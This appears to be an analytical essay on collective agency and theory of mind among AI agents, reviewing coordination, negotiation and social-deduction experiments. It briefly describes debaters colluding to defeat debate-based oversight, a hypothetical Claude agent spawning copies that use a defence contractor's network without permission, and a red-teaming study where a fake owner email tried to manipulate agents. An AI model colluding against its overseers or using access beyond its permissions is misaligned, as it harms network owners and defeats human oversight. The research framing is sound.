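It would be useful to know in advance that a group cannot form an agent with a goal of its own. Some proposals for supervising AI have two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and this safeguard fails if the debaters secretly work towards a common end. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that excludes some cases. A group's decision is not the decision of a non-trivial agent if

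- each member's policy stays the same whatever happens to the payoffs, the surroundings or the other members' policies, and
- the simpler model keeps apart all the situations that the detailed model distinguishes among the inputs to the group's decision.

The result also assumes that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some possible change in the detailed one.

A member with a fixed policy can still react to what it sees. For instance, Red might always stop for a pallet and drive around a box. But it cannot adopt a different rule when stopping becomes a worse option. If no member can change its rule, the group cannot either.

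The condition about situations keeps us from mistaking a change in situations for a change in policy. Suppose the simpler model records both pallets and boxes as "obstacles". If pallets then make up a larger share of the obstacles, Red stops for obstacles more often and the fleet seems to have become more cautious, even though Red's policy has not changed.

This guarantee does not cover debaters that learn from arguing with each other, because they change their policies in response to each other. A group that fails to meet the conditions is also not necessarily an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test itself to teams of language models, in which other researchers have already measured synergy between members.

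### Counting copies and sub-agents

With AI systems, it can be unclear how many members a group has. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents based on other companies' models. Months later, the FBI finds that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Claudes might be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

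Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a human who is responsible for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agents themselves. They argue that thick identification should follow the agents' goals. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves.

If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants. Then Anna will confess to any crime Betty commits, and may give Betty all her property so that nobody can seize it. To deter this pair, the law must treat them as one agent and punish both.

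Counting agents by their goals also gives sensible answers for AI systems. If two copies of one model negotiate a sale, one for the buyer and one for the seller, anyone dealing with them should count two agents, even though the software is identical. Conversely, agents built on different models may work so closely together that it is better to count them as one.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which studies how populations of AI systems might grow, uses a similar rule for coordinators. It counts a controller and its internal sub-agents as one unit "when they act as one system", however many machines or processes they use. The causal test can make this phrase more precise. Suppose a coordinator has ten sub-agents looking for the cheapest supplier, and the user then asks for the fastest one. If all ten change their search, a single-agent model predicts them well. If three keep looking for low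 prices, an observer needs separate models for those three.

However, the number of agents an observer counts in the same system can depend on what changes. The ten sub-agents may respond as one to a new user request, but if a network fault cuts one off, the observer will have to model that one separately to predict what it does next.

### Does the count depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. A frame consists of four choices:

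- where the boundary between the agent and its surroundings lies
- which variables to use in deciding whether the system causes its own actions
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In the same way, we could draw a learning program's boundary around a whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and the choice can affect which policy is best for the agent. Similarly, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° either has the goal of doing so or has no goal, depending on what we count as a meaningful goal.

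Abel and colleagues argue philosophically that these choices are arbitrary, leaving a formal proof to later work. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. An observer may choose any boundary, but how well the resulting model predicts is a matter of fact, as Dennett said of the intentional stance. In the simulation, treating the five countries as agents worked under median voting and failed under a random dictator. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing between frames. It would narrow the choice, though two observers who care about different predictions could still reasonably count agents differently.

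Another reply is that a real agent draws its own boundary. According to Fourie, some theorists require this, along with norms that arise from the system's own conditions of existence. On that basis, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude that current language models are not agents. These requirements stop the observer from choosing the boundary, but they also exclude systems whose behaviour people already predict by attributing goals to them.

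Arbel and colleagues would instead have the law create boundaries. They propose companies that humans own and AIs run, each with a digital certificate that an AI must use to act on the company's behalf. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, because anyone else might spend the company's money and computing power on something different. Companies that chose badly would tend to go broke. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect each surviving company to act like an agent with coherent goals. Nobody has tried this, and it would work only if the AIs could judge one another's goals, which is difficult for the reasons already discussed.

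### When the group and its members want different things

An outside agent usually has to choose a frame for a practical purpose. Suppose Green supplies computing power to the three agents and needs to know whether they will deploy their software. Agents 1 and 2 truthfully tell Green that they are against it. Green can rely on what they say if the group votes directly on deployment. But if the group votes on the premises, it will deploy the software anyway, and Green should get the computers ready.

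The procedure also determines whom Green should try to persuade. Convincing agent 1 that the software is safe is enough to bring about deployment under a direct vote, but changes nothing under a vote on the premises, where "safe" already has a majority. To stop deployment under a vote on the premises, Green could give agent 2 or agent 3 evidence that the software is unsafe. Giving agent 1 further arguments against deployment would achieve nothing, because it already opposes deployment.

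Once the group has decided, its goal better predicts what it does through its official procedures, while the members' goals better predict whatever it leaves to them. If agent 1 monitors the launch and can halt it, Green should expect a halt at the first sign of trouble. The same double attribution applies to Gilbert's hikers, who had a shared intention to reach the top but privately intended to stop halfway.

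Green also has to decide whose requests to follow. If agent 1 asks for a delay, Green should treat this as the group's request only if the group has authorised agent 1 to make it. If Green accepted unauthorised requests as the group's, any member could overturn a vote it had lost. But Green should still treat agent 1's judgement that the software is unsafe as evidence about the software, even though the group voted the other way.

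## What experiments show about attribution and cooperation

Green's conclusions about the three agents are useful only if Green acts on them. Language models don't always act on their conclusions. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a distinction Riemer and colleagues drew in 2025 between literal theory of mind, which is predicting a partner's behaviour, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction. If Green correctly predicts that the group will deploy its software but leaves its computers switched off, it has literal but not functional theory of mind.

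### Answering questions and playing a game

The best-known literal test is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched humans on false-belief tests of this kind. It was less reliable when researchers altered the stories, for example by making a bag transparent so that a character could see what was in it. Many of the errors disappeared when researchers spelled out in the question what such details imply, so the models may have had more trouble inferring those implications than reasoning about beliefs.

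Models may also have met many such stories in training. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, therefore used a game that requires players to act on what they infer. Two players each have a profession and see the same four words. They can't communicate, and they succeed if they choose the same word. Suppose one is a beekeeper and the other a candlemaker, and the words are "hive", "wick", "wax" and "water". The players know which of these situations they are in:

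| Who knows what | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Wax | It has something to do with both |
| Only the beekeeper knows the other's profession | Wick | The candlemaker has no reason to think of bees, so the beekeeper must adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Water | It is a common word that favours neither profession |

A choice that stands out to both sides in this way is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. These Schelling points are "epistemic" because they depend on what each player knows.

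Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most models made the match in 20% to 30% of games, usually because the player with more information failed to account for the other having less. When neither knew, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to reflect on the other player's identity and knowledge. With that prompt, most models made the match in 10% to 30% of games, and without it they almost always failed.

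Gemini's lead may be partly an artefact, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists and judged the models' reasoning. Each game paired a model with itself, so a player could do well by working out what it would choose in the other position. This makes the weaker models' failures more striking, because those models often ignored the other position.

The game also shows why success alone is poor evidence of attribution, since two players who both choose "hive" match whatever their reasons. Asking the models to reason explicitly tended to reduce unexpected matches like this one, but only sometimes increased expected ones.

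### A correct belief and an outdated plan

Goel and colleagues looked for the gap between literal and functional theory of mind in a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. For example, an agent might start washing dishes, notice that its partner has started washing them too, and carry on anyway.

Their agent keeps a probability for each task that its partner might be doing, and updates it from the partner's movements. Suppose it thinks the partner is plating food with probability 80% and washing dishes with probability 20%. The partner then takes three steps towards the sink, each with probability 0.2 for a partner who is plating and 0.7 for one who is washing. The new probability of washing is

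(0.2 × 0.7³) / (0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8 × 0.2³) ≈ 91%

If the agent was confident in its old estimate and the new movements are very unlikely under it, the agent drops its own task and asks a language model for a new plan. The comparison was ProAgent, a language-model planner without this mechanism. In the most open of three kitchens, averaged over three groups of partners, the results were:

| | Bayesian agent | ProAgent |
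|---|---|---|
| Identified the partner's task correctly | 79% | 78% |
| Chose or continued an unhelpful task despite a correct estimate | 20% | 41% |
| Did the same task as the partner | 15% | 30% |
| Switched to a useful task within three steps of contrary evidence | 66% | 39% |

The two agents understood their partners equally well, so the difference must come from how they used the information. A further comparison supports this. With partners who preferred plating and washing, the team averaged 1,080 points when the agent did not use its estimate, 1,190 when the planner could read the estimate, 1,405 when the estimate only triggered interruptions, and 1,533 with both. The scores varied a lot, with standard deviations over 400, and some other settings gave a different order.

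An agent can also avoid outdated plans by replanning frequently. Replanning every ten steps earned 1,490 points in the same setting but took 43 new plans per game instead of two, so in this case attribution mainly saved computation. Attribution also didn't make up for a weak planner, since at least one of two agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group.

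### Telling agents to think about each other

An easier intervention is to add a sentence to the prompt. Riedl (2025) tried this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know one another's numbers or the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

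The usual method of halving the range fails if every agent uses it. If ten agents' guesses must add up to 25, they would each guess 25, then 12, 6, 3, 1 and 2. Ten threes make 30 and ten twos make 20, so identical agents would alternate between 3 and 2 forever. To reach 25, they need to choose differently, for example with five choosing 3 and five choosing 2.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and the advice to halve the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum engineer who enjoys classical music. The third added an instruction to think through what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

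Riedl also asked whether each group behaved as a unit. One of the measures is

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents k of I(Xₖ now; V next)

Here V is the group's error, and Xₖ is the distance between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. The analysis records each only as relatively high or low. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. Suppose the total alternates between too high and too low, so that each error predicts the next perfectly and gives one bit of information about it. If no single agent's guess helps to predict the next error, S = 1 − 0 = 1, and the pattern belongs to the group as a whole. If all ten agents raise and lower their guesses together, each guess supplies the same bit, and S = 1 − 10 = −9.

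After correction for chance patterns, all three kinds of group typically scored above zero. They differed in how much information the guesses of any three agents jointly gave about the group's next error, which was close to zero without the instruction and clearly positive with it. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned collections of agents into integrated, goal-directed groups. It seems safer to say that it made the groups more predictable, because the measure detects statistical dependence. The causal test of collective agency would require changing the group's payoffs and checking whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

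The instruction also gave agents part of the solution by telling them to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower, and to adjust their own guesses "to complement the group". An agent could comply by moving away from the obvious guess, without forming a view of what any other agent believed.

Riedl's results for other models, with 100 groups in each condition, give the instruction little support:

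| Groups that found the target | Rules only | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Groups in every model succeeded more often with personas, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Adding the instruction to the personas lowered the success rate in three of the four models. In the GPT-4.1 groups, the choice of personas made no detectable difference, so the main use of personas may be to make identical agents behave differently.

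*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) studies a team of three agents that can talk to one another. The agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, and a district's health falls when it runs short of any of them. The researchers compared four versions of the team, in which the agents wrote down what they expected the others to do, their own beliefs about the city, both, or neither. A logic program checked the beliefs about the city for contradictions, and agents could revise them.

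Writing down expectations about others had no consistent effect across five models. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every version. Weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated worse as a result, though Llama 3.1 8B did best when it made predictions but kept no separate beliefs. The effect may have been weak partly because the agents already announced their plans in shared messages, which left less to infer. The logic program couldn't help with false predictions, because a belief can be consistent and still wrong. All five models were fairly old by 2026, and stronger ones might make better use of the extra step.

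### Making the attributions more accurate

Telling an agent to think about its partner may fail because it doesn't make the agent's conclusions more accurate. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToM2VEC* by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict its partner's reasoning as ten lists of numbers instead of a sentence. They took the targets from the partner's internal activity while it reasoned, and did not reward the model for doing well at the task. A list of numbers can represent several possible intentions at once, which a written sentence tends not to do.

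The researchers then compared scores in *Overcooked* with the agents' answers to multiple-choice questions about their partners. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The belief question asked each agent what its partner thought the agent was trying to do.

| | Average score | Partner's belief | Partner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 94.7 | 41.7% | 55.3% |
| Instruction to consider the partner | 96.4 | 40.0% | 56.3% |
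| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 46.7% | 61.3% |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 52.3% | 64.0% |

The instruction barely changed the agent's accuracy, so its small effect on the score is not surprising. Training in words made the agent noticeably more accurate but added only 2.9 points to the score, compared with 12 for ToM2Vec. This looks like another case of an agent not fully using what it knows, although the two kinds of training differ in more than one way.

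The researchers could check answers about actions against what the partner did, so those answers are better evidence than the answers about beliefs. For beliefs and desires, they had to ask the partner, which was itself a language model, and accept its answer as correct.

A copy as a partner poses a further problem, because an agent can predict it by working out what it would do itself in the same position, without learning anything about other minds. The trained agent's skill was not limited to copies, however, since it also improved its team's average by 17 points with GPT-5.4 and by 8 with Gemma 4, neither of which it had met in training. Similarity also helps when two players must choose the same word but hurts when ten players must choose different numbers.

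Sivakumaran and colleagues also gave an untrained agent its partner's true intention and next action, which raised the score to 117.7 and showed how much there was to gain. Knowing the intention may not have contributed to this increase, because an agent that knows its partner's next step can keep out of the way without knowing the partner's goal. Testing the effect of the goal would require an agent that receives only the goal. Another useful comparison would give the agent a plausible but false account of its partner's thoughts. If the score still rose, the agent would be benefiting from a reminder that it had a partner, not from knowing what the partner was thinking.

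### Cooperation and exploitation

Better attribution can help an agent cooperate or compete, depending on its role. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the same trained model in Decrypto, a game in which one player gives clues to a secret code, a teammate tries to decode them, and an opponent tries to intercept them. Over 1,000 games in each role, the same training raised the model's success rate from 10.4% to 14.8% as the teammate and from 87.4% to 93.5% as the interceptor.

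Negotiation mixes the two. Six parties with private preferences try to agree, and a deal needs the support of at least five. In 100 negotiations, the results were:

| | Deals reached | Agent's own score | Average score per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 62% | 59.2 | 54.7 |
| Instruction to consider the others | 68% | 61.5 | 56.8 |
| Training to describe others' reasoning in words | 64% | 60.8 | 59.2 |
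| ToM2Vec | 71% | 65.6 | 59.2 |

ToM2Vec did better than the untrained agent, both for itself and for the average party. It scored 4.8 points more for itself than the agent trained in words, but no more for the average party. An agent that understands the others' limits can find a deal they will all accept, and can also avoid giving them more than it has to. The results are consistent with ToM2Vec doing some of both. The lead over the simple instruction is only three deals in 100, which could easily be luck.

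Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, tested attribution in a game where hiding matters more. Five of the six players receive the same secret word, and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple" instead of "banana". At first nobody, including the spy, knows who the spy is. The players take turns describing their words truthfully and then vote somebody out. The spy wins if they survive until two players are left or if the votes stay tied for three rounds.

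The simplest agents made decisions directly from the descriptions. Others first inferred every player's role, including their own. A third design also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical steps, to test whether the descriptions fitted the words. Across four models that were already old by then, including GPT-4o, the spy won 23, 33 and 41 of the 240 games played with each design, respectively (9.58%, 13.75% and 17.08%). The difference between the first two designs could be due to chance.

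Even the best of these spies did poorly, given that a spy would reach the last two in a third of games if the votes removed players at random. Citizens benefited from attribution too. Those who inferred roles were between 9% and 23% less likely to be voted out than those who didn't, depending on the model. Neither result isolates the effect of attribution, because the agents that inferred roles also got an extra round of reasoning. A fairer comparison would have given the other agents an extra round on a different question.

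Quan and colleagues also report an "attributional score", which is higher when an agent's description resembles the citizens' word more than the spy's, and when it resembles the other players' descriptions. The score doesn't measure whether the agent identified the spy, and a spy who imitated everyone else without suspecting anything could score well.

The experiments therefore give little reason to expect agents to cooperate better just because they understand each other better. How an agent uses an accurate attribution depends on its own goal. An altruistic goal is not enough either. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen experiment, making a helper more altruistic did not help when it was wrong about the chef's goal.

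### Agents in ordinary use

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed six agents running on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and shared chat channels. Twenty researchers worked with them for two weeks and tried to make them fail. The study had no comparison group, so its cases show what can happen but not how often.

In several failures, agents lost track of who knew what. One agent announced in a channel that other people could read that it would reply "silently via email only". Another read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare.

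Two agents also received an email from someone who said he was their owner and that an impostor had taken over his chat account. They decided that the email was a trick, asked the person using the chat account to confirm this, and treated each other's agreement as further support. They were right that it was a trick, which a researcher had sent as a test. But an impostor using the account would have given the same confirmation, so the agents would have reached the same conclusion even if the email had been true.

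Sharing attributions also helped. One agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another complied with a similar request. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, the first warned the second that the requests followed a suspicious pattern, and they agreed to be more careful. Their suspicion made sense because people had been asked to break things, but in an ordinary office the same exchange could spread a mistaken accusation.

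### When a rule is enough

Some of these tasks need no attribution if the agents share a rule. In Rocca and colleagues' game, players told to choose the word that comes first in the alphabet would match every time, whatever they knew about each other. The beekeeper and the candlemaker, for example, would both choose "hive".

Riedl's guessing game has a similar solution, which is to number the ten agents from 1 to 10 and tell them to search for the group's total instead of their own guess. To try a total of 25, every agent chooses 2, and agents 1 to 5 add one. The agents can then find any target in at most nine rounds by repeatedly halving the range of possible totals, initially 0 to 500, without having to work out what the others are thinking.

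Riedl saw a small version of this in the experiments. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles about whether the others had changed their guesses, and never gave an answer. They did better after Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. A standing rule would also have kept Mu and colleagues' mismatched agents from failing.

A rule works only among agents that have it, and only in situations its author foresaw. In Goel and colleagues' kitchen experiments, the partners had their own preferences and shared no instructions with the agent, so it had to infer what they were doing from their movements.
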